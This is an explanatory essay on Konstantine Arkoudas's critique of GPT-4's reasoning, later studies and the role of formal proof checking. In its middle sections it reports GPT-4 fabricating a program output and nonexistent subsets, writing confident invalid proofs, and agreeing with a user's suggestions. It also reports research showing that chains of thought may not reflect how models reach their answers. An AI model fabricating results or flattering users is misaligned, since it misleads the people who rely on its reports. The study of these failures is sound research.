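# Konstantine Arkoudas on what language models can do and why their reasoning needs formal proof

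## Who is Konstantine Arkoudas, and what does he mean by reasoning?

Konstantine Arkoudas (born 1968) is a computer scientist who works on formal proof, developing languages and programs that let a machine check every step of an argument. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) turned to the technology behind the chatbot ChatGPT and argued that GPT-4, then the most capable system of its kind, was "utterly incapable of reasoning". He added that proof checking would matter more as such systems improved, and that fears of an AI takeover were far-fetched. He has not withdrawn his verdict on GPT-4, but he judges newer systems differently. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) call the debate over whether these systems can reason settled, and conclude that they can. Both judgements depend on what he means by reasoning,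 because he uses the word more strictly than most people do.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. During training, the developers adjust the model's numerical weights so that the tokens that actually come next in the training text get higher probabilities. No step in that procedure checks whether a sentence is true or follows from the one before. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes the successors of GPT-4 as a new kind of system, the "reasoning model", which writes out lengthy intermediate thinking before it gives a final answer.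 Arkoudas's 2023 papers predate these models.

### A career in formal proof

Arkoudas studied both computer science and philosophy to master's level and received his doctorate from MIT in 2000, according to his MIT page, *Konstantine Arkoudas*. His thesis, *Denotational proof languages* (2000), introduced a family of languages for writing, finding and checking proofs. *Type-alpha DPLs* (Arkoudas, 2001) describes the simplest class of these languages. A proof in this class resembles a program, and running it checks the proof. The check always finishes, in time proportional to the proof's length, but these simple languages cannot search for new proofs. A richer class can, but checking a proof in it may never finish.

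Arkoudas has kept using NDL, one of the simple languages. He taught logic with it at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), where he was on the research faculty in cognitive science, and two decades later he and Batzoglou had LLMs write proofs in it. His larger system, Athena, also dates from his time at MIT. It is an interactive theorem prover, meaning that a person writes the proof and the program checks it. According to the Athena project page, its proofs look much like pencil-and-paper ones. The program keeps an "assumption base" of the facts available at each point in a proof, and each successful step can add to it. Athena can also pass a problem to outside programs that search for proofs or for models. In their 941-page textbook, *Fundamental Proof Methods in Computer Science*, Arkoudas and Musser (2017) use Athena to teach students to read and write proofs.

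He has also applied proof to how machines behave. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* that a robot should take only actions it can prove permissible under a formalised ethical code chosen by humans. They preferred proof to testing because software can pass every test and still misbehave later.

Arkoudas spent most of his later career in industry, much of it working on language. According to *Konstantine Arkoudas*, a profile by KInIT, a Slovak research institute he advises, he spent seven years at Bloomberg, where he led the question-answering and auto-complete teams, and then ran language-understanding teams at Amazon. So he had built language products as well as provers before he wrote about LLMs. The GPT-4 paper lists his affiliation as Dyania Health, whose software reviews patients' charts to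 find people eligible for clinical trials (Cleveland Clinic, 2025).

### Arguments, entailment and proof

Arkoudas defines reasoning as the process of making arguments and, "more importantly", justifying them. An argument has a conclusion and a set of premises, which are the statements that the reasoner takes as given. The argument is valid if the premises entail the conclusion, meaning that the conclusion is true in every case where all the premises are true.

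Suppose that every nurse on a ward wears a badge, and that Mary does not wear one. These premises entail that Mary is not a nurse on the ward. The argument is valid even if half the nurses have in fact lost their badges, because validity requires only that no possible state of affairs make the premises true and the conclusion false. Now suppose instead that Mary does wear a badge, and that someone concludes that she is a nurse on the ward. One imagined case, in which every nurse wears a badge and Mary is a doctor who wears one too, is enough to show that this argument is invalid. Logicians call such a case, with true premises and a false conclusion, a countermodel.

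Arkoudas also gives the definition in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Each sentence corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. The premises entail the conclusion if every world in which they all hold is also a world in which the conclusion holds. (His footnote has the inclusion the wrong way round, an evident slip.)

Nobody can inspect every possible world, and a proof makes that unnecessary. It is a sequence of steps, each of which applies an inference rule to premises or to earlier results, and the last step yields the conclusion. Every rule must be sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. (Philosophers also call a single argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Arkoudas's 2023 paper uses the word of rules and methods.) The first argument about Mary has a short proof:

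1. Every nurse on the ward wears a badge (premise).
2. Mary does not wear a badge (premise).
3. Suppose that Mary is a nurse on the ward.
4. Then Mary wears a badge (from 1 and 3).
5. This contradicts 2, so the supposition is false, and Mary is not a nurse on the ward.

A checker can confirm this without knowing anything about nurses or badges. Bringsjord and colleagues print essentially the same proof in NDL, with letters in place of the sentences, and note that an early AI program, the Logic Theorist, proved the theorem in 1956. The pattern is called modus tollens, and one of the 21 problems Arkoudas gave GPT-4 depends on it.

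Everyday inferences are often looser than formal ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish two kinds of entailment. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", whatever "tall" and "thin" mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean, and they call this semantic entailment. In the 2023 paper, Arkoudas turns common-sense inferences into formal deductions by supplying their unstated premises, for instance that a person is alive until they die and does not come alive again afterwards. This is why his "liberal conception" of deductive reasoning can include questions about medicine and everyday life.

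### Why he tests only deduction

Deduction is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. Arkoudas contrasts it with two kinds of reasoning that go beyond their premises. In induction the premises make the conclusion likely. Someone who has seen many black swans, and no others, may conclude that all swans are black. His more technical example is linear regression. A program takes data on a number of car models, with the cylinders *c*, horsepower *h*, model year *y* and fuel mileage *m* of each, and fits a formula:

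*m* = *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*h* + *w*₃*y* + *b*

It chooses the numbers *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and *b* that minimize the mean squared error on the data. The formula can then make a prediction for a car outside the data, which the data support but do not guarantee. Arkoudas notes that much of machine learning is inductive in this sense.

Abduction is inference to an explanation. Arkoudas imagines coming home early, seeing a plumber's van in his neighbours' driveway and concluding that they are having plumbing work done. The guess is sensible, but the conclusion could be false even if the premise is true. The plumber may have parked there briefly, the neighbours may have bought the van, or the plumber may be a friend on a visit. Arkoudas writes that how to measure the quality of such an inference is an open question.

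Deduction does have clear standards of right and wrong, and it underlies most logical and mathematical thought, so it is the only kind of reasoning he tests. He also has some sympathy for "deductivists" such as the philosopher Karl Popper, who hold that it is the only real kind. He thinks the observer of the van has formed a hypothesis, not inferred anything. Arkoudas and Batzoglou later extended this view by redescribing linear regression as a chain of deductions from the data and some explicit assumptions (such as that old and new cases come from the same distribution) to the prediction. All the uncertainty then lies in the assumptions. They do not claim that all reasoning works this way.

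Restricting reasoning to deduction leaves out abductive reasoning, which a doctor uses to move from symptoms to a diagnosis and a programmer uses to guess at the cause of a bug. A test of deduction does not directly measure how well a model does either, so the title *GPT-4 Can't Reason* is broader than the evidence behind it. Arkoudas could partly reply that diagnosis also requires deduction, because someone still has to work out what a diagnosis implies and compare that with the findings.

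Philosophers have long puzzled over whether anyone can learn anything from deduction, a problem they call the "scandal of deduction". On the standard measure, the information in a statement is −log *P*, where *P* is its probability, so less likely statements carry more information. For a valid argument, the statement "if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion" holds in every possible case, so its probability is 1 and its information is −log 1 = 0. By that measure, every proof in mathematics carries no information. In 2023 Arkoudas left the puzzle unresolved, remarking only that few people doubt that mathematics extends our knowledge. Arkoudas and Batzoglou more bluntly call the usual contrast, on which only induction and abduction add information, "somewhat crude". The axioms of mathematics may have settled Fermat's Last Theorem all along, but nobody knew whether it was true until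 Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. This matters for the choice of test, because drawing out what premises already contain can be as hard as any intellectual work.

Arkoudas also counts the discovery of models and countermodels as part of reasoning. The search for a countermodel need not be deductive, but deduction can check the result, which is a claim that a particular case makes the premises true and the conclusion false. He treats computation as deduction too. If a function *f* doubles its input, then *f*(3) = 6 follows from the definition of *f* and the ordinary rules for equality and addition, so the calculation is a small proof. On this view, a wrong product is a faulty deduction, and a system that cannot multiply reliably has a defect in its reasoning. Some readers will find that harsh, since many capable people would use a calculator. He is more cautious about counting objects,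 which he says is "not necessarily a reasoning activity", though any generally capable reasoner has to be able to do it.

Arkoudas's emphasis on justification shapes his method as much as his choice of deduction does. A coin toss gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, and a model can do better by picking up on accidental patterns in the wording. For Arkoudas, reasoning means deriving the right answer "for the right reasons", so he reads a model's explanations and questions it about them, whereas most benchmarks score only the final answer.

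### Between the enthusiasts and the sceptics

In January 2023, two months before the release of GPT-4, Arkoudas wrote a commentary on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. He tried it informally on subjects that included everyday physics, other people's states of mind, spatial inference, simple logic and mathematics. *Philosophy & Technology* later published a modified version of the commentary as *ChatGPT is no Stochastic Parrot* (Arkoudas, 2023). Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had made the phrase "stochastic parrot" famous in 2021. It describes a system that strings words together by their statistical patterns, with no grasp of meaning. Arkoudas thought the technology had outgrown the label. He wrote in his GPT-4 paper that LLM-based systems "build genuine abstractions and can exhibit creativity", and that ChatGPT was a seminal breakthrough. He also thought its limitations in reasoning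 were much more severe than most people believed.

Arkoudas can praise language models and still criticize their reasoning because he means something narrow by "reasoning". A model may form useful general concepts and combine them in ways nobody has written down before, but still make mistakes about what follows from what.

In the GPT-4 paper, Arkoudas criticises both camps in the wider debate. He writes that the enthusiasts rely on scaling "laws" (projections of how performance grows with a model's size and training) that rest on flimsy evidence. He also finds something dogmatic in their belief that training a model to predict the next token will produce a general reasoning engine. He considers the sceptics' arguments serious but vague and mostly a priori, meaning that they are based on general principles and not on tests of any particular system. His example is the claim that "LLMs lack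 a model of the world".

He considers the strongest a priori argument to be the one from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide, for every argument in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is valid. An LLM is an algorithm, so no LLM can either, whatever its size or training. Simpler logics have algorithms that always give an answer, but in the worst case the known ones typically take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

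Arkoudas then gives two replies on behalf of the enthusiasts, and calls them cogent. The first is that real problems tend to be easier than the worst case, because they have structure that clever algorithms can exploit. Programs such as SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, succeed on a great many inputs despite the theoretical limits. The second is that humans cannot solve every problem either, and a machine does not need to. A system that reasoned like "a well-trained engineer of average intelligence" would be remarkable enough, and the theorems do not rule it out. These replies seem right to me, and they seem to show that the argument is not a special objection to LLMs, since the same limits apply to every theorem prover, including Athena.

 

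Arkoudas still thought such a system implausible, because people experiment, make and refute conjectures, invent concepts, and go back to whoever posed the problem. They do not seem to solve problems by predicting likely tokens. But he distinguishes how a solver reaches its solutions from which solutions it produces, and only the solutions matter for a claim that a model reasons as well as an engineer. He would test that claim empirically for each model, by questioning it and analysing its replies. His 2023 verdict therefore applies to GPT-4 and leaves open what a later model might do.

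### Two readings of "GPT-4 can reason"

Arkoudas concluded that the claim he set out to refute was false on both a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that GPT-4 reasons as well as an average human, and the strong one is that it reasons well enough to serve as an off-the-shelf component in science, medicine and engineering.

The two readings call for different evidence. A few elementary failures, if they recur, count heavily against the strong reading, because engineers need methods that work on every input. As Arkoudas puts it, nobody wants a bridge that is 90% likely to stand. Correct answers to other problems do not make up for these failures.

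The weak reading requires a comparison with people, and Arkoudas is less consistent about which people he means. He says a random person from the street can't be expected to reason correctly, and likens untrained reasoning to singing in the shower. Elsewhere in the paper, though, he has in mind a well-trained engineer, who reasons much better than average. He distinguishes slips from incompetence instead of measuring a human baseline. A careless or tired person corrects a mistake when someone points it out, but he thinks a person who kept making GPT-4's mistakes under repeated questioning would lack basic concepts such as entailment, however many other problems they answered correctly.

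## Did GPT-4's failures show that fluent answers are not reasoning?

They did, in part. Arkoudas showed that GPT-4 could write a confident, well-organised proof of a false statement, and that it often could not repair the proof after he pointed out the mistake. His transcripts are weaker evidence that it could not reason at all, because he chose the problems himself and did not report how often each error occurred. Other people also soon got correct answers to some of the same questions.

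### The 21 problems

Arkoudas put 21 short problems to GPT-4 in conversation and questioned it about its answers. He judged the replies by hand and concluded that GPT-4 had solved none. He made up most of the problems and altered the rest, so that the model would be less likely to recognise them. They include multiplying two numbers, telling left from right, scheduling, colouring a graph and proving statements in logic.

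Arkoudas avoided standard benchmarks partly because of data contamination, the presence of test problems, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. OpenAI had checked for it by searching the training data for three random 50-character extracts from each test question, but Arkoudas points out that this search would miss reworded questions. Contamination makes a model look better than it is, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 failed. It matters more when a model does well on existing tests, such as professional exams, because those results may partly reflect memory.

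His other reason was that a model could give right answers for wrong reasons. Earlier models had learned to rely on cue words such as negations, or on how many words two sentences shared. Arkoudas thought no automatic score could tell a valid derivation in English from an invalid one. He therefore had to read each derivation himself, which kept the set small.

Some of the failures are obvious. Arkoudas told GPT-4 that Mable had a normal heart rate at 9 am, had normal blood pressure at 7 pm and died at 11 pm. When he asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 answered that it was impossible to say.

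In another problem, Arkoudas gave GPT-4 eleven even numbers and asked how many subsets of them add up to 37. The answer is none, since even numbers never add up to an odd one. GPT-4 wrote a suitable Python program and then made up an output of 4. When he asked to see the four subsets, it listed sets containing 9, 21, 27 and 35, none of which was among the eleven numbers. After several corrections, it gave three genuine subsets, but they add up to 36, 36 and 38.

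A clearer example is a problem about five stacked blocks, in which the second from the top is green and the fourth is not. GPT-4 had to decide whether a green block must sit directly on top of a non-green one. The answer is yes, because if the third block is green, it sits on the non-green fourth, and if it is not, the green second block sits on it. Instead of covering every case, as a proof must, GPT-4 tried two particular colourings, misread one of them and concluded that the premises did not settle the question.

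### Modus tollens and the seven cards

In the most revealing exchange, Arkoudas tested modus tollens, the pattern in the proof about Mary's badge. He asked GPT-4 for a countermodel, in which *P*(*x*) implies *Q*(*x*), *Q*(*a*) is false and *P*(*a*) is true. No such countermodel exists, just as Mary cannot be a nurse without a badge in a ward where every nurse wears one.

GPT-4 offered an interpretation anyway. It took *P* to mean "even", *Q* to mean "positive" and *a* to be −2. It noted that some even numbers are negative, which means that *P* does not imply *Q*, but still declared all the conditions satisfied. When Arkoudas asked why the first condition held, GPT-4 tried two more interpretations, found that both failed and wrote that there might be none that worked. He then asked it to prove either that one exists or that none does. It replied with a "formal proof" that one exists, giving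 an interpretation in which *P* is true of *a* and *Q* is true of nothing. It called the implication "vacuously true", which means that its first part is never true, although it had just made *P* true of *a*. When he questioned that, it produced a fifth interpretation with the same flaw.

His first request was somewhat misleading, because "find a model" suggests that one exists. But his later question was neutral, and GPT-4 still gave the wrong answer after coming close to the right one.

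The Wason selection task is a standard test in the psychology of reasoning. In Arkoudas's version, seven cards each have a number on one side and a colour on the other. The visible faces are 50, 16, red, yellow, 23, green and 30. The solver must say which cards need to be turned over to test the rule that if a card shows a multiple of 4, the opposite side is yellow.

| Visible face | Turn it over? | Reason | GPT-4's choice |
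| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Yes | Any colour but yellow would break the rule | Turn |
| Red, green | Yes | A multiple of 4 on the back would break the rule | Leave |
| Yellow | No | Any number may have yellow behind it | Turn |
| 50, 30 | No | Neither is a multiple of 4, so any colour will do | Turn |
| 23 | No | Not a multiple of 4 either | Leave |

GPT-4 chose four cards, only one of which was among the three that needed turning (a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1/3). It said it would turn 50 and 30 because a yellow back on either would show that multiples of 4 are not the only numbers with yellow backs. This treats "if" as "if and only if", which would require turning all seven cards. But GPT-4 left 23 alone because it is not a multiple of 4, and neither are 50 and 30, so no single reading of the rule explains its choices.

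### Slips and missing competence

Arkoudas takes such contradictions as a sign that GPT-4 lacks competence, rather than as slips, because pointing them out often did not help. One furniture-arranging problem required that nothing be to the right of item E. GPT-4 repeatedly proposed layouts that broke this condition, agreed each time that it had made a mistake, and finally wrote that no valid layout existed, although several do. In a logic problem, it assumed that an arbitrary object had a property and concluded that every object did. It withdrew this step when Arkoudas questioned it, but relied on the same confusion in its final answer.

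GPT-4's record is more mixed than Arkoudas's conclusion suggests, because two of its errors look like slips by his own test. It wrote a bogus proof about relations between sets, but once Arkoudas identified the unjustified assumption, it correctly concluded that the claim was false. It also corrected a mistake about entropy when he pointed out that it contradicted a formula GPT-4 had quoted.

Some of GPT-4's reversals may also have come from a tendency to agree with the user. Arkoudas's scheduling problem, about the order of four tasks, has nine solutions, of which GPT-4 found four. He suggested the other five one at a time, and it accepted each. When he then asked whether it was sure there were no more, it listed wrong ones. But this tendency cannot explain every failure. In a problem about two commuters, GPT-4 rejected a correct counterexample from Arkoudas on the grounds that 8:45 was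 exactly 30 minutes after 8:30.

GPT-4's errors may also be weaker evidence about its competence than the same errors would be in a person. GPT-4 could state that a graph of *n* points, all joined to one another, needs *n* colours. Yet it wrongly described a six-point graph as one of these and coloured it with two. If a person did that, we would suspect that they had memorised the theorem without understanding it, and Arkoudas draws the same conclusion about the model. This assumes that abilities go together in the model as they do in people, but a language model might fail at one part of a task for reasons that have little to do with whether it can handle the others.

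### Cherry-picking and the reruns

Arkoudas expected critics to accuse him of cherry-picking, and he replies that he was not estimating how often GPT-4 succeeds. He says that people who debug a program or look for a countermodel to a supposed theorem are looking for failures, and that a car buyer who finds a flat tyre need not be impressed by the other three. This is a good defence of his case against the strong reading, but not of his case against the weak one, which depends on how often GPT-4 succeeds. His claim that GPT-4 is "utterly incapable of reasoning" is also universal, so sound reasoning on even one unfamiliar problem would refute it. Arkoudas acknowledges the model's "sporadic displays of ingenuity", but he does not report how many other problems he tried.

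Users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, reran some of the problems in August 2023. One of them, owenversteeg, got correct answers on the first five: the blocks, Mable, the commuters, the entropy question and one about whether Boston is to the left or right of someone in South Dakota facing Texas. GPT-4 then failed the card task, as it had for Arkoudas. Other users reproduced the Boston and Mable errors. A commenter got the wrong answer about Mable with no special instructions, but after the same user described the model as "good at reasoning", it replied that Mable was probably alive.

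The fullest check concerned a formula with 27 negation signs in front of *p*. When Arkoudas asked how many there were, GPT-4 answered 28 and so concluded that they cancelled out. Another commenter, benlivengood, asked in ten separate sessions whether the number was odd or even. GPT-4 counted 27 signs in three sessions, 26 in five, 25 in one and 24 in one. Only four sessions had an odd count, even including the mistaken 25, so a coin toss would have done slightly better on average.

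A third user blamed the failure on the model receiving text as tokens instead of single characters, and reported that GPT-4 always got the logic right when the question stated that there were 27 negations. If so, the failure was mostly one of counting, and comparing the model to a confused human would be misleading here.

These are informal checks with different prompts and settings. owenversteeg did not post the five successful transcripts, so readers can't check whether the explanations were sound, which is what Arkoudas cares about most. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If GPT-4 had a 50% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, it would solve five in a row once in 32 attempts but fail all 21 only once in about two million. The choice of problems, the wording and the version of the model probably all contributed.

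This is hard to sort out because Arkoudas does not name the exact version of GPT-4 he used. He warns that answers can vary between runs and that OpenAI might change the model at any time, but writes that in his experience the errors "tend to be robust". He gives no success rates, though he remarks that repeated counts of the negation signs varied widely. owenversteeg wrote to him about the discussion, but there appears to be no public reply, nor any rerun of the full set of problems on current models.

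owenversteeg also objected to the card task itself. According to this user, fewer than 10% of the 36 statistics students in the original study solved it, which makes it a strange test of whether a model reasons as well as people do. The user added that "showing a multiple of 4" could refer only to the visible faces. That is a fair point about the wording, but it does not rescue GPT-4. On that reading only the 16 needs turning, and GPT-4 turned three other cards as well.

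### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Arkoudas treats GPT-4's explanations as evidence about its reasoning. In several transcripts, however, GPT-4 gives its answer before its explanation. An LLM writes its text in order, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce the answer in those cases. Reasoning models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This improves their results, but the steps may still be a poor record of how the model reached its answer.

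Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several experiments on this question. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found that it did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model that the group trained only on correct steps still sometimes wrote invalid steps before reaching a correct solution. William Merrill and colleagues at New York University showed in 2024 that rows of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. Weiyan Shi and colleagues studied leading open models on mathematics questions and found that 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer.

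A large share of the steps in Shi's result did matter, so the chains are not mere decoration. Kambhampati offers the hypothesis that they work somewhat like mumbling to jog one's memory, making the model more likely to retrieve something useful from its training. The researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that findings on smaller open models may not carry over to the best commercial ones, whose makers do not publish the raw chains. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the sceptical reading and maintains that his company's model reasons as a human would.

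These findings weaken only part of Arkoudas's argument. If a correct explanation need not reflect how a model got its answer, an incorrect one need not either, so GPT-4's muddled explanations are weaker evidence about its inner workings than he assumes. But he also defines reasoning as justifying a conclusion, and a justification can be good or bad whatever process produced it. GPT-4's proofs were invalid, and someone who relied on them would have been misled.

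A less direct test is to change a question in ways that should not matter. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned school mathematics problems into templates to vary the names and numbers. In some versions they also added a clause with an irrelevant number. Accuracy dropped by up to 65 percentage points, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The researchers, most of them at Apple, concluded that the models were matching patterns.

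*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, retested the irrelevant clauses on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released that part of its data, so the retest used new clauses written by an LLM, and the drop was almost the same. Another LLM, GPT-5.5, then removed every clause that might reasonably affect the answer. One such clause, that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", could well change the total. With only the clearly irrelevant clauses left, the drops shrank to between 0 and 2 points, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

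The post presents this as evidence that the old findings no longer describe the best models. But GPT-4o's drop vanished too, so the result seems to be better evidence about the original test than about progress. The filter is also a weakness. It kept only 117 of 945 questions, and a second LLM would have kept about three times as many, though the drops were insignificant with that selection too. More seriously, an LLM filter may keep only the clauses that LLMs can easily ignore, so human judges would have made a better filter.

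Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, challenge the Apple paper's statistics. They re-evaluated 20 open models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and argue that many of the drops are statistically weak and that biases in the dataset explain part of them. They also identify specific ways in which models do fail.

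### Are people any different?

*LLMs can't reason?* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, endorsed Arkoudas's paper, and several readers wondered how much human thought is imitation too. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a version of that question in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) by giving 142 people and 46 LLMs short everyday scenarios, each with two possible completions. People chose the right one 71% of the time, and their errors often resembled the models'.

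Details that should not matter made a large difference. In one scenario, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people are asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. Most people (79%) correctly answered "colder", but fewer than 1% did when the coffee was replaced with a stew. In a follow-up with 70 more people, those who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later, and would even defend their answer. Studdiford and Lupyan cite Arkoudas and argue that, by the standard he and others apply to LLMs, humans do not "really reason" either.

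They also looked inside the models, mainly gemma-4-12b. They changed either a relation that matters ("north of" to "south of") or a detail that does not (a painting to a mountain), and measured which attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, responded to each kind of change. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant details made the model's answers less like people's, and had a much larger effect than switching off the heads that responded to relations. This suggests that the model's answers resemble people's because it matches patterns. The experiment could not directly test whether human brains work the same way.

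The stew result may partly reflect how people interpreted the story. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score below 1% suggests that people shared a different reading, perhaps that Ali was turning on the stove to heat the stew. They could sensibly assume that the stove was mentioned for a reason, as they would with a number in a mathematics problem.

The study also does not fully rebut Arkoudas's argument about competence. Studdiford and Lupyan asked people the same question twice but did not show them their mistakes, and they write that people can step back and recognise such errors. In the worst of Arkoudas's exchanges, GPT-4 could not do this reliably. But the study does undermine any claim that inconsistency across similar problems is enough to separate LLMs from human reasoners. The strongest models it covers, DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%, were more accurate than the participants,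 and their answers were less human because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

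## Can formal proof make the output of language models trustworthy?

If a model gets 90% of everyday inferences right, its users still have to find out which answers are wrong. Arkoudas's remedy is proof checking, which works very well for anything people can state exactly in a formal language. By 2026 LLMs were writing formal proofs millions of lines long, far more than he expected of them. But many of the things people want from a model can't be stated exactly, and a proof is of little use if the statement it proves isn't what they meant.

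### Factual and logical errors

Arkoudas called a factual mistake, such as the wrong date for a treaty, an empirical hallucination, because it concerns "this particular world". He thought that retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents to draw on, could limit these errors. Logical errors are harder to prevent, because entailment must hold in all possible worlds and no collection of facts about this one can establish it. If the problem is new, there is also no existing answer to look up.

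He applies the same distinction between knowledge and reasoning to programming. Explaining how to unzip a file in Python takes only knowledge, which is easy to find on the web, but determining whether a particular program of many thousand lines always produces correct output takes reasoning. The distinction is less clear in mathematics, where a model can find most of what it needs to do in a published proof. Arkoudas's point still holds, since the model could copy the proof incorrectly or apply it to a case it does not cover.

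### Finding a proof and checking one

First-order logic is undecidable, as Arkoudas stresses, but a program can search for proofs in it. It can list every possible proof, shortest first, and stop when one reaches the desired conclusion. The program will eventually stop if the argument is valid, but it may run forever if it isn't, and there is no general way to tell when to give up.

Even when a proof exists, the search for it can be hopeless in practice. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps. But a machine can check a finished 20-step proof by comparing symbols in only 20 lines.

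Proofs written for people are much harder to check than formal proofs, because they leave out steps that the author considers obvious. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and reviewers worked on it for two months before one of them asked the question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

Arkoudas proposed two ways to check the reasoning of LLMs. Developers could require a model to write its reasoning in a symbolic notation that a proof checker can read, or they could "potentially" train other LLMs to check reasoning in ordinary language. The second option would cover far more of what people ask, but the checking model can make mistakes too. Only the first gives the guarantee he wanted, that an invalid step cannot pass however plausible it sounds.

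### The compiler

His last and hardest problem for GPT-4 shows why plausibility is not enough. It concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into simpler instructions. This one translates expressions made of whole numbers and the four operations of arithmetic. An interpreter, *I*, computes the value of each expression, so *I* of "5 − 3" is 2.

The compiled code runs on a machine that keeps a stack of numbers. The command `push(n)` puts *n* on top. The commands `add`, `sub`, `mult` and `div` each take the top two numbers off and put the result back, with the top number as the first operand. `exec(P, S)` is the number left on top after the machine runs program `P` starting from stack `S`. The compiler, `T`, turns the constant *n* into `[push(n)]`. For a sum it writes the code for the second operand, then the code for the first, then `add`:

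`T(sum(e1,e2)) = T(e2) @ T(e1) @ [add]`

`@` joins programs, and the other operations follow the same pattern. The equation `exec(T(e), []) = I(e)`, where `[]` is the empty stack, holds for every expression `e`. Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to prove or disprove this claim.

GPT-4 chose a sensible method, structural induction, which proves the claim for constants and then for larger expressions by assuming that it holds for their parts. But this assumption, the induction hypothesis, is too weak here. It covers only what happens when `T(e2)` runs by itself from an empty stack. In the compiled sum, more commands follow `T(e2)`, and `T(e1)` starts with a number already on the stack. GPT-4 tried to get around this with an expression that put a number where `exec` needs a stack. When Arkoudas pointed this out, GPT-4 apologised and repeated the mistake.

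The way out is to prove something stronger, which gives the induction more to work with. Arkoudas says that the claim needs a variable for the stack. The following version also has a variable for whatever commands come next. For every program `C` and stack `S`:

`exec(T(e) @ C, S) = exec(C, I(e)::S)`

Here `n::S` is the stack `S` with *n* on top. The equation means that running the code for `e` and then `C` gives the same result as running `C` with the value of `e` already on the stack. For a constant, the definitions are enough:

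```
exec(T(const(n)) @ C, S)
  = exec(push(n)::C, S)        definition of T
  = exec(C, n::S)              definition of push
  = exec(C, I(const(n))::S)    definition of I
```

For a sum, the proof uses the hypothesis once for each operand:

```
exec(T(sum(e1,e2)) @ C, S)
  = exec(T(e2) @ T(e1) @ [add] @ C, S)     definition of T
  = exec(T(e1) @ [add] @ C, I(e2)::S)      hypothesis for e2
  = exec([add] @ C, I(e1)::I(e2)::S)       hypothesis for e1
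  = exec(C, (I(e1) + I(e2))::S)            definition of add
  = exec(C, I(sum(e1,e2))::S)              definition of I
```

The other operations work in the same way. Setting `C` and `S` to be empty gives the original claim.

Arkoudas accepts that strengthening a hypothesis like this takes considerable experience. He was more concerned that GPT-4 could not detect its own errors. He changed the compiler so that it wrote the code for the first operand first, which makes it wrong, and GPT-4 produced a "proof" that this version was correct too. A calculation of 5 − 3 is enough to refute it:

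| Step | Correct compiler | Stack (top first) | Reversed compiler | Stack (top first) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `push(3)` | 3 | `push(5)` | 5 |
| 2 | `push(5)` | 5, 3 | `push(3)` | 3, 5 |
| 3 | `sub` | 5 − 3 = 2 | `sub` | 3 − 5 = −2 |

Reversing the order doesn't affect sums, because 3 + 5 = 5 + 3. In its first proof for the correct compiler, GPT-4 worked out only the sum case and wrote that similar reasoning covered the rest. With the reversed compiler, that shortcut would hide the bug. A formal proof has to include the subtraction case, which would require `I(e2) − I(e1)` to equal `I(e1) − I(e2)`, and no checker would accept that.

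People rarely proved real software correct because the proofs took so much work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites seL4, a project whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. LLMs have reduced that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

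### Does using a reasoner require reasoning?

In 2023 many researchers hoped to overcome the weaknesses of LLMs with neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. An LLM could, for example, pass logic problems to an automated reasoner, a program that searches for proofs or countermodels. Arkoudas thought this might work for toy problems but doubted it would work for much beyond those.

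His reason was that the LLM would have to choose a suitable reasoner, judge whether a single call was enough, translate the problem into the reasoner's notation and translate the output back. The choice of reasoner matters because more powerful tools are harder to use. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* contrasts SMT solvers, which accept only a simple logical language but are predictable enough for Amazon to run them a billion times a day, with interactive theorem provers, which can express nearly any mathematics but are notoriously difficult to use.

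Harder problems also require planning, which means dividing the problem into parts and deciding what to try next. Arkoudas objected that "planning itself requires reasoning", so the LLM would need the ability that the tool was supposed to provide. He added that even simplified forms of planning are PSPACE-complete, so no fast algorithm for them is known, and that realistic forms are undecidable. He called it naive to expect generic LLMs, as then understood, to plan with any success.

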